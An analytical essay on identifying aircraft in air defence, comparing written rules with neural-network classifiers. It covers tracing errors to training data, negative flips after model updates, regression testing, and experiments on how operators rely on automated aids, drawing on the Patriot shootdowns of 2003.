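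Attackers use this method to fool image classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) calls one such attack "a counterfactual by a different name" and says that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images. *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (2023) lists realism and changing few features as desirable properties of a counterfactual.

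Investigators can use a radar simulator to make realistic changes, such as turning the simulated jet 10 degrees or removing a fuel tank, and run the new echo through the classifier. The result is only as reliable as the simulator. A test flight past the same radar would be better evidence, if the air force has a similar jet available.

### Tracing an error to training examples

An inquiry might also ask which recordings taught the network to make the mistake. The influence of one recording is

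influence = score after training on everything − score after training without that recording.

Measuring a recording's effect directly means retraining the network without it, so testing every recording means retraining once for each, at least. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for just 50 examples in a small language model, which took 2,550 training runs. Each removal needed 50 repetitions because training involves chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on identical data can give different networks. If a jet's score varies between 48% and 62% by chance alone, a change of 3 points after removing one recording is little evidence that the recording mattered.

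Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining, based on how each example affects the network's weights. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them on small language models. To confirm that a model had learned a particular grammatical feature or fact from the sentences containing it, they removed all those sentences and trained a second model. They then checked whether influence functions identified the same sentences. The highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the feature or fact.

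*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) links a classifier's wrong label to particular regions of particular training images. The method found examples that caused errors, and shortcuts that ordinary attribution had missed. An air-defence inquiry could use it to look for mislabelled recordings. But none of these methods can trace an error to a recording that was never made, and the classifier may have mislabelled the diving jet because nobody had recorded jets diving that fast.

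### Narrowing a rule and retraining a network

Suppose the written missile rule has caused the loss of a jet like track C, and engineers raise its descent limit from 10 to 15 degrees. They can tell that the change affects only the labels of silent tracks faster than 250 metres per second that descend at between 10 and 15 degrees. These tracks are no longer labelled missiles and no new ones are, so the change cannot cause the rule to mistake another friendly jet for a missile. Planners can look up which known missiles approach at those angles and decide whether to accept missing them.

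Retraining can move every weight. Suppose engineers add recordings of diving jets to the invented classifier's training data, and the new fit is

z = 0.014 × speed + 0.02 × angle + 2 × silence − 9.8.

| Silent track | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet, 520 m/s, 20° (the one shot down) | 55% | 47% |
| Friendly jet, 560 m/s, 3° | 25% | 52% |
| Anti-radiation missile, 480 m/s, 40° | 86% | 43% |
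| Anti-radiation missile, 800 m/s, 30° | 98% | 98% |

The new classifier no longer makes the reported mistake, but it endangers another jet and misses a missile that the old one caught. Engineers could find such errors on paper if the classifier had three weights, but with millions they can find them only by running both versions.

A network can sometimes be repaired without retraining. Raising the score needed for "missile" from 50% to 60% would also have saved the first jet and, like narrowing the rule, can only remove alarms. Engineers could count how many recorded missiles the network would then miss, but for a large network they could not describe those missiles by speed and angle.

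### How often updates break what worked

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case a negative flip if the old version labels it correctly and the new one does not. The negative flip rate is

cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all test cases.

Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights each labelled 78.3% of a standard set of photographs correctly, yet their labels differed on 10.4% of them. If the gains and losses were equal, replacing one network with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no gain in accuracy.

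Adding classes, as an army would after discovering a new missile, can make this worse. After an ordinary update, the rate of negative flips, where the new model misclassifies what the old one got right, was 9.15% on photographs of the original classes (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*).

An air-defence classifier should have far fewer negative flips, which are cases that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong, because their rate cannot exceed the new version's error rate. But even when the error rate is low, an update can change which aircraft are misclassified. If the old version mislabels 4 of 41,000 friendly flights and the new one mislabels 3, all 3 may be flights that the old version labelled correctly.

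A small update can do more damage than full retraining. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated learned driving planners on one group of scenarios at a time. Updating only small add-on modules on the group labelled "stationary" increased the average error of planned paths in six other groups by about 8 metres. Retraining the whole network did roughly half as much damage. The training recipe may have contributed.

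### Catching and limiting negative flips

Regression testing runs a fixed set of old cases through every new version before release. It needs fewer labels than measuring accuracy, because a negative flip, a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, can occur only where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 500 of a million recorded tracks, people need to examine only those 500. They can't shorten the list by predicting which cases an update will harm, at least for language models, where *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign works everywhere.

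*Pioneer Agent* (2026) automates such a test for small language models and rejects an update if it causes errors on more than two cases the model previously got right. In its spam filter, adding missed spam to the training data repeatedly caused false alarms on ordinary messages. The test detected these errors, and the system then added ordinary messages that resembled spam. Similarly, engineers who retrain a classifier on missiles it missed could find that it starts to misclassify friendly jets as missiles.

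Other methods reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs, with extra weight on cases it had labelled correctly. When they retrained a smaller network, this cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% but slightly raised the overall error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the flip rate to 1.70%, but took about 15 times as many parameters. Ricci and colleagues reduced their flip rate from 9.15% to 6.02%, though overall error rose from 32.9% to 34.1%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the old and new weights. In *ContinualDrive*, mixing older data into the training removed the damage from the "stationary" update unless that update came first.

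None of these reaches zero. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions another approach, which keeps the old version running and combines its answers with the new one's. A battery could recommend an engagement only when both versions label the track a missile. The old version would also have called every such track a missile, so the update cannot create a new false alarm. In the example above, both friendly jets would be safe, but the battery would miss the missile travelling at 480 metres per second.

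### Rule changes cause regressions too

Supporters of learned classifiers can reply that software engineers coined the term "regression" for ordinary programs, long before anyone applied it to networks. In a large system, changing one rule affects how others apply. After the descent limit rises to 15 degrees, the software no longer classifies track C as a missile, so it applies the rules for aircraft. If those rules leave the track "unknown" and the airspace is "weapons free", the battery may still fire at it.

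A change to a points system like Patriot's affects more aircraft. Suppose a track needs 50 points to count as a friend, and engineers cut the award for flying in the safe corridor from 40 to 30 because enemy aircraft have begun to use it. Every friendly aircraft that scored between 50 and 59 points, including the corridor award, becomes "unknown", whatever its other points were for.

A readable change can still have unexpected results, so engineers need regression tests for both kinds of classifier. Rules are still easier to repair than learned classifiers, because engineers can search the text for everything that uses the changed label or award, and can switch off one rule without changing the others. This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. No public study appears to have measured negative flips in Patriot or Aegis, so outsiders can't tell whether updates to these systems cause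 fewer new errors than retraining would.

### Records for an inquiry

Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence and War* attributes errors in military AI to the training data, the algorithm, or the user's interpretation of the result. To determine which of these caused an error, investigators need the same records as for a rule-based system: raw sensor data, the exact software version and settings, and a timed log of what operators saw and did.

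To reproduce a network's mistake, investigators need its exact weights, because retraining on the same data may produce a network that labels the misclassified jet correctly. They also need the training data, with a record of who labelled each recording and how, to find mislabelled examples and gaps in the data.

In Small Wars Journal, Ruzic proposes that contracts require logs that nobody can alter and a documented history of the training data. Ruzic also wants commanders to be authorised in advance to switch off a faulty model in the field. They would need a tested older version or a manual procedure to fall back on, and the logs must be preserved when they switch.

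## What operators understand of rules and of networks

Only the operators can catch a wrong label before a launch, and they are more likely to catch one if they know which tracks the system tends to get wrong. Patriot's crews in 2003 did not have this knowledge, although supporters of written rules often assume that readable criteria provide it. Experiments with other programs suggest that showing people how a program works does not reliably help them notice its mistakes.

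### What Patriot's crews believed

After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley found that the Army had let users keep believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with ballistic or anti-radiation missiles. Tests had shown that it did, but crews' training, tactical procedures and unit standing orders never covered this. Patriot had seemed to succeed against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and afterwards its organisational culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

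Hawley puts little of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. After 1991 the Army shortened their training and lowered the experience level of the crews. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery and battalion stations that control launches. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard.

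Engineers could read the criteria by which Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, but this did not help crews who had never learned that a descending jet could meet those criteria. A single warning in training might have helped more, namely that a friendly jet descending towards the battery without answering IFF may appear as an anti-radiation missile. An instructor could get that warning from the text of a rule or from test flights. Test flights could also reveal such errors in a neural network, though an army could just as easily fail to warn crews about them.

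According to Hawley, Patriot crews' courses were still not much longer in 2017 than before the war. An Army evaluation of a later software upgrade concluded that the upgrade demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. Hawley took this to mean that, without better training, Patriot had become too complex for its crews to use effectively. He also distrusts questionnaires about what crews understand, because operators new to a function often "don't know what they don't know". Experiments can avoid this problem by measuring what people do.

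### Relying on an aid that is often wrong

Engineers have designed equivalents of IFF for ground troops. A soldier sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target, and a friendly soldier's equipment returns it. With such devices in mind, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked them whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

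The students could go wrong by relying on the aid too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). The misuse rate was 27% and the disuse rate 13%. Misuse was more common whatever the aid's reliability, even when it was wrong on about 90 of the 226 slides. Patriot's crews might therefore have trusted their system too much even without the Army's encouragement, though the comparison is loose because the students had no lives at stake.

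*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested an identification aid on an infantry rifle at 100% and 60% reliability. The experiment was small, with apparently 12 participants. Reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they shot at, and the size of the effect depended on visibility. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, and using the aid barely slowed them down. These results are somewhat encouraging for supporters of learned classifiers, because if people rely on an aid whether or not it is reliable, making it more accurate may protect more friendly troops than asking people to be more sceptical.

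### Learning where a classifier fails

An operator's mental model of a classifier can cover how it works or when it goes wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a classifier's decision boundary, which separates one label from another, from its error boundary, which separates the inputs it labels correctly from those it labels incorrectly.

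Knowing the decision boundary of the invented missile rule doesn't help an operator tell a real missile from a mislabelled jet, because every track with a missile symbol has already met all three conditions. To tell them apart, the operator needs to know something about jets and missiles. In the invented data, jets flew at 150 to 300 metres per second and missiles at 600 to 900, so a crew could learn to doubt a missile symbol on any track slower than 600. That habit would help with track C, at 280 metres per second, and would be equally useful if a network had produced the symbol.

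Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how people learn an error boundary. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The player could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and the button earned nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays when

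4 × p > 16 × (1 − p),

or when p is above 80%. Players had no way to learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by finding out when to trust Marvin.

Marvin was a simulated classifier whose errors the experimenters scripted, for example by making it wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour did not matter. Players earned more when the errors followed one combination of two features than when they followed two such combinations. They generally earned less when each object had more visible features.

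Players found random errors harder to learn. In some versions Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects in a certain group and always right on the rest, and players' choices improved with practice. In another version it was wrong on 85% of the group and 15% of everything else, and the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Outside the group, accepting Marvin's judgement earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so a player who gave up and always pressed the button lost very little. Each version also had only 25 online workers. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably made learning look easier than it was.

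These results favour a classifier whose mistakes follow a simple pattern. A rule with three conditions is more likely to make such mistakes than a network with 80,000 input values, because operators can't see most of what the network uses. Bansal and colleagues give this difference between what the machine uses and what people can see as one reason why its errors can look random to them. Rules can have the same problem. A Patriot console could not show that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, so operators could distinguish that jet from others that descended in the same way only by its failure to reply, and a missile would not have replied either. Some failures of learned classifiers, however, are easy to remember, such as Project Maven's reported trouble with tanks in snow.

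Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate classifier can be the better choice if people can learn where it fails. Suppose one classifier mislabels 20 of 10,000 friendly tracks, with no pattern the crew can see, and the crew catches 2 of the mistakes. Another mislabels 30, all of them silent jets in steep dives, and a crew that knows this catches 20. The battery would engage 18 friendly aircraft with the more accurate classifier and 10 with the other.

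Crews have far fewer chances to learn than players of the game, who found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. In the 2003 war, 40 American Patriot batteries fought 11 engagements, or about one for every four batteries, so almost all of a crew's experience has to come from simulators. If a classifier mislabels one friendly track in 2,000 and a trainee sees 100 ordinary recordings a day, the first mistake would appear after about 20 days. Instructors therefore need to select mistakes to show trainees. They can construct examples of a rule's mistakes from its text, but they have to find a network's mistakes by running it on recordings, and might miss whole kinds of error.

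### Updates that undo what crews have learned

The same six researchers studied software updates in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). A new version can be more accurate than the old one and still make the team of person and machine perform worse, because it makes mistakes on cases where the person had learned to trust it. They measure compatibility as

cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

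Even a slightly incompatible update can lead a battery to engage more friendly aircraft, as an invented example shows. A classifier mislabels 20 of 10,000 friendly tracks, all of them silent jets in steep dives. The crew knows to check these and catches 16, so the battery engages 4. An update halves the mistakes to 10, but 6 of those are jets in sharp turns, which the old version labelled correctly. The crew catches 3 of the 4 familiar mistakes and none of the new ones, so the battery engages 7. The update's compatibility is 99.94%, because it still correctly labels 9,974 of the 9,980 tracks that the old version got right.

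Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates in tests on data from three high-stakes fields. They propose a penalty for new errors during retraining, similar to the penalties that limit negative flips.

Crews also need to be told about the changes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) describes how developers can test an AI on particular groups of cases and then show users short statements of how well it does on each. A battery's crew might be told, for example, that the new version mistakes about one in 50 sharply turning jets for a missile. Engineers who compare two versions of a network already have a list of tracks on which the versions disagree, and could write the briefing from that. When a simple rule changes, showing crews the changed line may be enough, but a change to a large points system would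 need the same kind of testing before anyone could explain its effects.

### When people can see how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence against relying on readability. Four experiments with 3,800 people tested whether seeing inside a model helps people to use it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model fitted to past sales. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula with its weights.

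The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. After practising on ten apartments and learning their real prices, participants who had a model worked through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

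People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better, but they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely than anyone else. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who had only the black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave much the same result.

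The researchers suspected that people overlooked how odd the apartments were because the formula gave them too much to look at. Their fourth experiment supports this. When an on-screen message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

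A console that showed each condition of the missile rule beside its limit could have a similar effect. An operator might check that 280 is more than 250, that 12 is more than 10 and that there was no IFF reply, and then accept the label without asking whether a jet was due home. A message that the track is slower than any recorded missile would direct the operator's attention to the right question. To show such a message, either someone has to decide in advance which tracks need it, or the system has to reliably detect unfamiliar ones.

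The experiment isolates the effect of readability because both versions made the same mistakes. The black box was the same formula with its weights hidden. A written rule and a network would usually make different mistakes, and the simpler pattern of the rule's errors might make up for any distraction from the extra information. The participants were also members of the public, who received a flat $2.50 in the first experiment. Trained crews might handle the extra information better, or worse if they had only a minute.

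*From Use to Oversight* (2026) found a similar effect in a smaller experiment with language software. Forty-eight people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally offered ungrammatical suggestions prepared by the experimenters. Participants whose instructions described the system's structure understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

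Hawley argues that operators need to know how a system's algorithms determine what it does. The apartment experiments are compatible with this, because a crew could study the rules in training and see only warnings on the console. The cover-letter results are harder to reconcile with it, because those participants received their explanation before they started. The explanation may have described how the assistant worked without enough detail about when it failed.

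### Showing the classifier's confidence

A network can give the crew a confidence score, and such scores affect what people do. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection task and advice from an imperfect aid. The aid was either an expert or a novice, and its confidence was 75%, 50% or 25%. Participants were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert. This is sensible if the confidence is accurate, but people who respond the same way to an overconfident network, such as the Air Force program that General Simpson described, would follow its wrong advice.

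Even an accurate probability can be hard to use in air defence. Suppose the console, after correcting for how rare missiles are, gives a track a 12% probability of being one. If the firing threshold is 5%, as in one of the earlier examples, the battery should fire. But operators who comply more readily with confident machines may read 12% as a reason to hold fire. The console could show the threshold next to the probability, though the crew would then depend on whoever chose it.

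*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used a generative AI less after they had seen it make more errors. The 577 participants could use the AI to produce diagrams, and the experimenters made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. Networks sometimes fail on cases that look easy to a person, and this result suggests that such failures need not destroy operators' trust. The researchers left for later work the question of whether people can learn which cases a network will get wrong.

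### What a crew can check in one minute

The table shows what different consoles could display to the crew about two silent friendly jets from the earlier examples. Track C closes at 280 metres per second and descends at 12 degrees. The other jet dives at 520 metres per second and 20 degrees, outside the safe corridor.

| On the screen | Track C | Diving jet | What it prompts the crew to check |
|---|---|---|---|
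| Written rule, with each measurement beside its limit | Missile, over by 30 m/s and 2° | Missile, over by 270 m/s and 10° | Any measurement close to its limit |
| Speed, beside the speeds of recorded jets and missiles | In the jets' range | Between the two ranges | Whether a friendly jet is due |
| Network's score | 5%, so no missile symbol | 55% | Nothing in particular |
| Condition that failed in the guarded design | Speed below 400 m/s | None | Whether that condition really failed |
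| Novelty flag, from the three-standard-deviation limit on speed | None | None | Nothing |

The rule's display helps with track C but is misleading for the diving jet. The jet's speed is more than twice the limit, which looks like strong evidence, but the limit is too low. The network's score is a better warning for the jet. The novelty flag fails in both cases, and when such a flag appears, it gives the crew a reason to distrust the label but no indication of what the object is.

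The speed comparison is useful for both jets and needs neither kind of classifier, since the track record already includes speed. An army could add it to a rule-based or a learned system. But the comparison depends on the radar. If interference created the false ballistic missile near Karbala in 2003, as Hawley believes, its displayed speed could also have been false.

Time limits how much of this a crew can use. Suppose, with invented timings, that a missile symbol appears one minute before the last moment to launch. The crew needs 10 seconds to notice and read the symbol and 5 seconds to order a launch, which leaves 45 seconds for checks. Repeating the IFF challenge takes 5 seconds, and asking battalion headquarters by radio whether a jet is due takes 30. The crew can do both, but the remaining 10 seconds are too few for a second radio question. In the Tornado's case, the repeated challenge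 would probably have gone unanswered, and the radio question would have had to pass through a neighbouring battery.

On the same timings, a crew with ten seconds could not read the symbol and order a launch, let alone check anything. Hawley thinks the battery that shot down the Tornado had less time than that. The crew's decision would depend on the label and on what they already believed about such labels. The choice of display would hardly matter, but a guard condition that blocks the recommendation could still protect the jet.

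The philosopher C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College is less worried about classifiers than about AI that plans operations. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that tested reliability is an adequate basis for trusting a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check its answers and have it retrained if it is faulty. Pfaff accepts that they may not be certain at the time. A battery with a minute or less to decide may have no conclusive check until its crew examines the wreckage, so later verification can improve the next version of the program but cannot help the crew with that decision.

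### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these experiments compared a written rule with a neural network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest by showing and hiding the same formula, and only their experiment used a real model's actual errors. In the others, the experimenters scripted the errors or set the aid's reliability or confidence. None tested air-defence crews with a minute to decide whether to fire. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect the way people and machines work together.

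Mistakes were also far more common in these experiments than they should be in a battery. Dzindolet and colleagues' aids were wrong 10% to 40% of the time, and the diagram generator up to 50%. If one label in 2,000 were wrong and each track took ten seconds, a participant would work for more than five hours, on average, before seeing a mistake. At that rate, giving each participant ten mistakes to catch would take about 56 hours. Making errors more frequent saves time, but it is likely to make participants more suspicious than a real crew would be.
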